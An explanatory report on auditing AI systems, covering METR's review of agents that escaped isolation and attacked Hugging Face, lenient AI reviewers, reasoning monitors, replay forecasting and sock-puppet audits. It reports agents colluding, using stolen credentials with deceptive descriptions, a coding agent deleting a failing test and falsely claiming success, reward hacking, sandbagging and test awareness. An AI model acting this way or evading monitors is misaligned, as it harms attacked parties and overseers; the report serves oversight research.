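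In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what was in effect a large audit of the incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

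Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the amount of text to 10,000 novels. The three investigators could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

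The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how broadly an analyst read its instructions. In one search for agents interested in a particular kind of cheating, a narrow reading put the share at 20% or more, while earlier, looser searches that counted some related behaviour put it at around 50%.

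More worryingly, the analysts sometimes sided with the agents they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

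METR saw no clear case of an analyst lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. Some of the records were also missing or falsified, so even a perfect reader would have had an incomplete account.

Albergotti takes the episode as evidence that using AI to keep AI in check "came up short". That fairly describes the AI analysts' reliability. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. But it also says that an investigation of this kind would have been completely infeasible in six days without the AI analysts. The realistic alternative was to review a few dozen transcripts, which might have missed how the agents worked together. Findings that the investigators could check against the original messages deserve the most trust. Summaries of an agent's motives deserve less, because a sympathetic analyst could do the most harm there.

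### Shared blind spots

About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that reviewed them, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so a reviewer may accept an argument for the same reason that the audited agent did. It may also have the same gaps in its knowledge. If an assistant gives a wrong answer about public benefits because it learned an outdated rule, a reviewer that learned the same rule will mark the answer correct.

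A reviewer's preference for its own work can add to this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. The study found that more capable models were no less prone to this bias and could be more so, so auditors can't assume that the next generation of models will remove it.

METR's investigation can't show whether its AI analysts were lenient because they came from the same developer as the model they were reviewing. All of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no reviewer from another developer to compare them with. Another possible explanation is that a model reading a long transcript absorbs the point of view of whoever wrote it. Hall and Thompson have begun studying whether a model can fairly audit others from the same company.

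A reviewer can also be too weak for the job. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers gave agents a hidden task alongside an ordinary one and asked another model to flag it. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This could be a problem for audits of the newest systems, because the strongest models sometimes refuse to act as reviewers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to label the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

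### Reviewers that depend on readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers can read it if the developer makes it available. METR tested how much this helps by hiding the reasoning from its reviewers. They detected reward hacking about as well without it, although few of those transcripts had visible reasoning to hide. They got worse at detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that cheating usually leaves traces in the code, whereas a deliberately poor answer may look like an honest mistake.

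In a case from Zhang's study, a coding agent's reasoning contradicted what it told the user. The agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that was failing, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. A reviewer who saw only the final message would have had no reason to doubt it, but one who compared the code before and after could have found the deletion without reading the agent's reasoning.

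METR also rewrote the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, more digressive or multilingual, and the reviewers did about as well as before. Messy reasoning therefore seems not to hinder reviewers much, but the rewritten versions generally still contained the intention to sabotage. Reasoning that reads well and omits that intention is a harder problem. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

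Reviewers should check an agent's reasoning against evidence the agent didn't write, such as file changes, test results or a user's later complaint. To detect sandbagging, METR suggests comparing a model's performance across many tasks, because an unexplained drop on a single subject may be a sign of it, while one poor result proves little.

### Human checks and second opinions

The best-supported remedy is to have people read some of the transcripts. Anthropic tested its alignment audit, which looks for harmful tendencies in a model before release, on three saboteur models. The automated auditor alone exposed one of them. A human auditor found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that automated scoring had rated highest for concerning behaviour. The scores were useful for choosing which transcripts to read, even though the automated conclusions were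 not reliable enough on their own.

As with targeted log samples, some of the effort should still go to randomly chosen transcripts with low scores. People also need enough context to disagree with the AI, and METR's investigators found short excerpts hard to interpret on their own. A human check adds little if the person accepts the AI's draft unchanged, as most of the students testing the shopping assistant did.

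A second AI reviewer, preferably from a different developer, is cheaper. How much it helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose both have 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are unrelated. In the example of 100,000 transcripts with 1,000 bad ones, the auditor could combine them in two ways:

| Rule | Bad transcripts caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
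|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Flag if both agree | 640 | about 250 | 72% |
| Flag if either does | 960 | about 9,650 | 9% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree makes the flags much more reliable but misses more failures. Accepting either reviewer's flag catches more failures but makes the flags less reliable, which may suit an auditor who has to catch nearly everything and can check 10,000 flags. If the reviewers make exactly the same mistakes, both rules give the same result as a single reviewer. Real pairs will share some mistakes but not others, and an auditor can measure the overlap by running both reviewers on the same human-labelled transcripts.

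Developers can also train models to audit, but the training has to penalise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors to investigate models with hidden behaviours. When they rewarded an auditor simply for concerning findings or for identifying the behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they still had to include models with nothing to find to keep false positives low.

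Using reviewers from several developers also requires those developers' cooperation. OpenAI's safety filters initially interfered with METR's analysis of material about hacking, and OpenAI had to give the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. An outside auditor who wanted a second opinion on the same transcripts would need similar access to another company's model and OpenAI's permission to show that model the logs.

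## Replaying real conversations through a model

A log review can assess only the model that wrote the logged answers. A developer about to replace that model also wants to know how the new one would treat the same users. Replay can estimate this by having the new model write the next response in real past conversations. OpenAI published its version, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams and colleagues give the full details, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes the method.

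Deployment Simulation is mainly useful for auditing a deployed system's successor. A log review already shows how a released model answered, so replaying its own conversations through it is useful mostly for checking whether the replays are realistic.

### The procedure

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
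2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write instructions telling the AI reviewer how to recognise each one, and freeze those instructions.
5. Have the reviewer label the responses. The share it flags for each kind of failure is the forecast for that failure after release.
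6. After release, run the same reviewer with the same instructions on the new model's production traffic, and compare the results with the forecast.

Keeping the reviewer's instructions fixed ensures that a gap between forecast and outcome cannot come from a change in how the reviewer counts failures. But the comparison does not test the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer misses half of all failures in both the replays and the production traffic, the forecast can match the measured failure rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

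The rates in this method are also per response, not per conversation. If a fault occurs once in a conversation with five responses, its per-response rate is one-fifth of its per-conversation rate.

### Four releases and 20 kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With four releases, they could make three forecasts, each using one model's conversations to predict the behaviour of the next.

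The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, helping with violent crime, or reinforcing a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive behavior. For example, "lying about tools" means misstating or inventing a tool's results, and "confirmation hacking" means asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

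Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind test; the team made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay environment more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April. This was after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results, so the researchers could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcome.

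### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a failure will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods on 27 cases, nine for each of three new releases.

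In 13 of those cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). The gap was narrower across all 27 cases, where replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concern extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so each comparison was a tie, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. This is fair, since a test that always gives zero cannot reveal a change. But without extremism, replay was right in nine of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller advantage for replay than the overall 92% against 54%.

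The difficult prompts also predicted the wrong direction of change for help with violent crime. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of those prompts, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, yet in real use the rate of unsafe answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. Replay predicted the fall. Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them are a small and unusual part of what people ask, so a model can improve overall while doing worse on them.

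Replay is better at predicting the direction of a change than exact rates, because the direction comes from comparing two replayed models, and a bias that affects both largely cancels out. For harassment, the replayed rate was about half the real rate for both GPT-5.1 (34.2 against 70.4 per 100,000) and GPT-5.2 (29.2 against 56.0), but it fell between the two models, as the real rate did.

### The harder comparison: assuming nothing changes

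An operator can also forecast without any testing by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Replay did not beat this "no change" forecast overall. It came closer to the real rate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence that replay was better).

The score measures how surprising the real result would be if the forecast were true. If a forecast gives a failure the probability *p*, and the reviewer flags *K* of *N* production responses, then:

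**score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N**

A lower score is better. Because the formula counts individual responses, a moderate error on a common failure can raise the score more than a huge error on a rare one. The table gives six of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | "No change" forecast | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
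| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | Replay |
| Confirmation hacking | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | Replay |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | Replay |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | "No change" |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | "No change" |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | "No change" |

Replay did much better than the other forecast on lying about tools, but worse by almost the same amount on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, without which the two forecasts would have performed almost equally well.

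A copying mistake also affected the comparison, making replay look better than it was. The registered "no change" forecast for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it helped move the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected an error in the forecasts based on difficult prompts. Replay still beat those forecasts on average (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because the correction came late.

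They emphasise that replay did better where it matters most, beating a prediction of "no change" on eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because "no change" was wrong for all 11 by selection. An operator deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which failure rates will change that much.

Even so, replay can warn that a failure will become more common, which a "no change" forecast can't. It correctly indicated that lying about tools would become about three times as common. OpenAI puts the median error across all three releases at 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a failure with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to notice a tripling, unless the forecast is one of the occasional very bad ones.

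### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of GPT-5.1's replays would have revealed the fault before release, even though nobody had been looking for it and the original conversations did not need to contain it. This is the best evidence that replay can find new kinds of failure, but it is a single, fairly common example, found in retrospect. The same search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour was more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the search would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.

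Replay was much worse at predicting how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, when the rate in fact roughly tripled.

### Unrealistic environments and outdated conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each failure:

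- the forecast, from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4
- a check, from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4
- the real rate in GPT-5.4's production traffic

The check and the real rate come from the same model and the same mix of conversations, so a gap between them points to the environment. The forecast uses the same model and environment as the check but older conversations, so a gap there points to the conversations. The two errors multiply, so they can offset each other when one lowers the rate and the other raises it. For example, suppose the real rate is 30, the check gives 15 and the forecast gives 20. The environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by a third, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

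The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate the replays differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. A mismatch like this can greatly change how often a particular fault appears. Calculator hacking, for instance, requires a working browsing tool and a model inclined to misuse it, so a small difference in how the tool behaves could remove most cases.

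OpenAI regards this as good news, since engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right for GPT-5.4, but the breakdown covers only that release. For sexual content in GPT-5.2, the replays gave a rate of 37.8 per 100,000 with openings from GPT-5.1's conversations and 100.3 with openings from GPT-5.2's own. The real rate was 88.7, so the environment was fairly accurate, and the error with the older openings seems to have come instead from a change in what people were asking for.

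Using newer conversations should reduce this second kind of error. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover more situations and seasons, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replay should reduce this problem, because a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose.

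Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. They also had monitors check the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. The conventional tests ranged from mathematics and programming problems to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

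| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier seems to have relied largely on obvious clues in the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replays lack these clues unless the original user included them.

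All three rates are slightly lower for replays than for production traffic. A reply in the forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, which can make a model suspect it is being tested even in real use. If so, replays seem realistic partly because they contain fewer of these surprises than real use does.

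The result is still strong evidence that replays of ordinary chats do not look like tests, but weaker evidence that a model behaves the same way in replays and real chats, since a similar rate of suspicion doesn't prove similar conduct. Two of the three measures also work only if the model writes down its suspicions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much better at controlling what appears in it. Future comparisons may therefore have to depend more on the classifier.

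The problem of models recognising tests, which replay avoids, has grown. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a set of invented scenarios. The model's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

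### Simulated tools for agents

Replay is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. The files and services will have changed by the time of the replay, and reconstructing them exactly may be impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be worse, because it could cause real damage during the audit.

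Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a command, this model wrote the reply that the real tool might have given. They tested the method on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original tasks and GPT-5.5 was the agent in the replays, where GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

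A simulator with no further information has to invent the contents of files it has never seen. The researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- The record of the original task. If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands and report what happens.
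- A searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other conversations, which shows what a typical reply looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the opening of a task followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulated ending was produced without the extra help, GPT-5.4 picked it 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

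This is a large improvement, but the judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, and AI agents had tuned their prompts over eight rounds. A different judge might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The record of the original task helps least when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, which may happen when an agent has begun to misbehave in a new way.

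A more direct check is to compare failure rates in the replays with those in real use. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates were similar ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). The replays also indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has continued to use the method for newer agents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Any bias in the environment that affected both models equally would not distort this comparison. However, Astra's reasoning gives reviewers less evidence than Sol's, so part of the drop may come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

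### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat is a public collection of one million such conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and consented to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting failure rates with the real rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given failure less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

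This accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. It is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to measure a modest improvement between two releases. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor who estimates 20 cases per 100,000 should therefore allow for a real rate between about 2 and 220 per 100,000.

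Replaying WildChat conversations can also reveal faults that did not exist when the conversations took place. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these replays about as often as in real use, although the models that originally answered the users did not do this.

The estimates were much worse for six failures that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six. A few extreme misses probably dominate one average and not the other. Weak estimates for these failures are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3%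 contained only a greeting.

These real rates also came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much less common than in Codex. WildChat may therefore predict a coding agent's behaviour less accurately than it predicted these rates.

Outside auditors also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the AI reviewer, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Most of the increase came from one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. A reviewer can often see from an answer that a tool result is invented, but may need the reasoning to see that the model was uncertain about what it wrote.

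An auditor can also use WildChat to compare developers by giving every company's model the same openings. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies this way, and their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a tool that uses invented scenarios. But they could check the failure rates only for OpenAI's models. WildChat began as ChatGPT traffic, so it may represent ChatGPT's users better than those of other chatbots. To find out, another company would have to compare WildChat results with its own private logs.

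### What replay leaves out

Deployment Simulation generates a single response, and the earlier answers in the conversation still come from the old model. Suppose the old model has encouraged a user's belief that they are under surveillance for 20 messages. The replay can show whether the new model goes along with the belief at message 21, but not whether it would have encouraged the belief from the start. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result is reassuring for failures that a reviewer can recognise in one response, but less so for harm that builds up gradually.

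Replay also lacks the user's reaction, so a reviewer would have to recognise the spreadsheet fault in the running example from the request and the code alone.

The replayed traffic also covers only part of ChatGPT's use. Besides conversations with attachments and those of business customers, the researchers excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, and traffic from other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models. They checked the forecasts against production traffic with the same exclusions, so a good result doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate for the excluded uses.

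Rare failures are also hard to measure this way. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The spreadsheet fault, which occurs in one conversation in 100,000, could be well below that limit. If the average conversation has five user messages and only one of them triggers the fault, it occurs once in 500,000 messages.

Larger samples would help with rare failures, but not with uses that don't exist yet. If the new assistant is the first that can edit a user's files directly, no old conversation will contain a request that depends on this ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from fairly similar models and do not show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. To test a new ability before release, auditors have to invent the situations.

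## Testing with invented users and scenarios

Replay starts from a real conversation, so auditors who have no logs, or who want to test a situation no user has met yet, have to invent the user, the situation or both. Outside researchers have audited social networks this way for years, because anyone can open an account even if the company shares no data. Newer tools do the same for language models, using one model to invent the scenario and play the user.

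### Accounts that pose as users

A sock puppet is an account that researchers control and that imitates a user. A typical audit has four steps:

1. Build a profile, for instance by declaring an age or by watching a set of videos so that the platform learns what the "user" likes.
2. Act out some behaviour, such as always clicking the first recommendation.
3. Record everything the platform shows.
4. Repeat with accounts that differ in one attribute only, and compare the results.

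Observing real users cannot replace the fourth step. Suppose 12% of the posts a platform shows to 60-year-olds are about politics, compared with 7% for 25-year-olds. The platform may be reacting to age itself, or to clicks, if older people click on more political posts. A researcher could run two sets of accounts that follow the same rules for clicking, with one set declared to be 60 and the other 25. If 8% of the posts shown to the first set and 7% of those shown to the second are about politics, age itself adds one percentage point for accounts that behave like these. The rest of the gap between real users must have some other source, such as their behaviour.

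Each set needs several accounts, because a platform can show identical users different things by chance or because it is testing a new feature on some of them.

### How the script shapes the answer

Audits of YouTube have reached opposite conclusions. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) contrasts Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), who found that the site favoured popular videos over niche ones, with Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who found that it promoted niche and extreme ones. To see how much the method matters, Chandio and colleagues ran pairs of simultaneous audits that differed in one setting.

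In one experiment, researchers trained YouTube accounts on 32 videos, either fringe material such as flat-Earth clips or popular videos on the same topics. Each account then opened a fringe or popular starting video and followed the recommendations. The starting video affected the recommendations much more than the 32 training videos did. Two auditors using identical profiles could therefore disagree about YouTube's recommendations because they started from different videos.

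Other choices mattered less. Accounts that were not logged in but kept YouTube's cookies could substitute for real accounts, and the accounts did not need to watch each training video to the end.

No audit of this kind can follow every recommendation. YouTube offered at least 40 after each video, so ten clicks in a row allow about 10 quadrillion paths, of which Chandio and colleagues followed five.

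On a real platform, auditors can see that two methods disagree but not which is right, because the company keeps its algorithm secret. *Auditing the audits* avoids this problem by testing audit methods on a simulated version of Twitter whose ranking rule the researchers wrote. They trained a program on data from volunteers to predict which tweets a person would like or retweet. They used a database of French political tweets to build timelines for 6,363 real accounts over 15 days in March 2023. One version of the timelines ranked tweets by the sum of the predicted chances of a like and a retweet, and the other showed the newest tweets first.

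When the researchers separated users by political leaning, the ranking favoured whatever each user already agreed with. Auditors who pooled all the users could instead conclude that it favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left, as Huszár and colleagues (2021) had found on Twitter itself.

A ranking rule that treats both political sides alike can still amplify one side's content more if that side has more users. Suppose 60 users lean right and 40 lean left, and a newest-first timeline would show both groups equal amounts of each side's content. Compared with that timeline, the ranking shows every user 20% more content from their own side and 10% less from the other. Across all 100 users, right-wing content is then shown 8% more and left-wing content 2% more.

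*Auditing the audits* also argues for realistic settings. In one earlier Twitter audit, Bartley and colleagues used eight accounts that each followed 55 to 59 others, all from a list of pro-science and anti-science accounts, and never liked or retweeted anything. The paper's own simulation treats each timeline as independent, though, so it cannot show how a puppet's clicks change what the puppet sees next.

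### Bots that copy a real person first

If a bot that clicks every recommendation ends up watching partisan videos, the recommendations are not necessarily the cause, because the person it imitates might have chosen something more partisan without them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed their study to compare what a bot watches when it follows recommendations with what the user would have watched otherwise.

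One YouTube study selected 125 sequences of 120 videos, each watched by a real person, from the browsing histories of 87,988 Americans. Ninety-three came from a group with heavy far-right viewing, which made up only about 1% of all the sequences in those histories. For each selected sequence, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random sidebar video, and the third took a random homepage video.

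On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch.

This need not contradict audits in which partisan bots received partisan recommendations, because recommendations can lean the same way as the viewer and still be milder than what the viewer would pick. But YouTube was already making recommendations when the person chose the videos in their real history, so those recommendations may have shaped their choices. The experiment therefore compares an ordinary mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone, and does not show what people would watch if YouTube recommended nothing.

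In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history. This fits the finding by Chandio and colleagues that recent viewing influences recommendations most. Auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same account depending on whether they checked the sidebar or the homepage.

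### 1,120 AI agents on X

A script that always clicks the top video does not behave much like a person, so Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They based 14 personas on US census data and a Pew Research Center classification of voters, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political type. They gave GPT-4o each post with the persona's description, and it chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

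Each persona controlled 80 accounts. Twenty had X profiles that matched the persona. In each of three other groups of 20, one detail differed: the declared age, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the IP address. GPT-4o received the same persona description for all 80 accounts, so the researchers could separate the effects of the profile from those of the behaviour.

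The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each had eight sessions a day, split equally between the "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. The researchers recorded more than 200,000 post views. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in For You than in Following. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

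| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

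These are relative changes. Toxic posts had one of the largest, but their share of the feed rose only from 3.9% to about 5.4%, while the share of political posts rose from 38% to about 43%.

*Auditing the audits* explains why the split by political leaning matters. Left-leaning accounts saw 22% more right-leaning content in For You. They would have seen less if X merely gave people more of what they agreed with. The algorithm's ranking is not the only possible cause, because For You also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

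Changing the profile had little effect on average. Only two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. But when Morosini and colleagues looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Some changes pushed content up for one persona and down for another, so their effects cancelled out in the average. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

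The size of the study is also a little misleading because all 80 accounts of a persona share one description. The comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning users therefore depends on just 14 personas.

The agents were probably also much more active than real users. Their instructions encouraged them to interact with at least one post in five, whereas the volunteers whose data trained the simulated Twitter liked about one tweet in 183. The first figure covers any interaction and the second only likes, but the gap is so large that X may have learned the agents' tastes unusually fast.

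### Petri: a model that invents the whole situation

A sock puppet is an invented user on a real platform. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, invents the surroundings as well. A run works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to test, such as whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer.
2. An auditor model turns this into a scenario. It writes the standing instructions, defines the tools and plays the user.
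3. When the audited model uses a tool, for instance to open a file, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
5. An AI reviewer reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models on 181 such instructions. Two auditors each ran every instruction once, and three AI reviewers scored each transcript, which produced 1,086 sets of scores per model.

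The scores are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how common a behavior is in real use. If 20 of the 181 scenarios give a model a chance to deceive, a model that always does so will deceive in 11% of transcripts. Adding 20 more such scenarios would raise the figure to 20% for the same model. Comparisons can also be noisy, because Petri normally generates a new environment for each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that this makes repeated runs of the same scenario hard to compare.

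Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the newest major version, Petri 3.0, was released in May 2026 as the project moved to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Version 3.0 lets researchers change the auditor and the audited model's set-up separately. Its Dish add-on runs the audited model inside the software that customers use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, that software supplies its own instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

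### Measuring whether a scenario looks real

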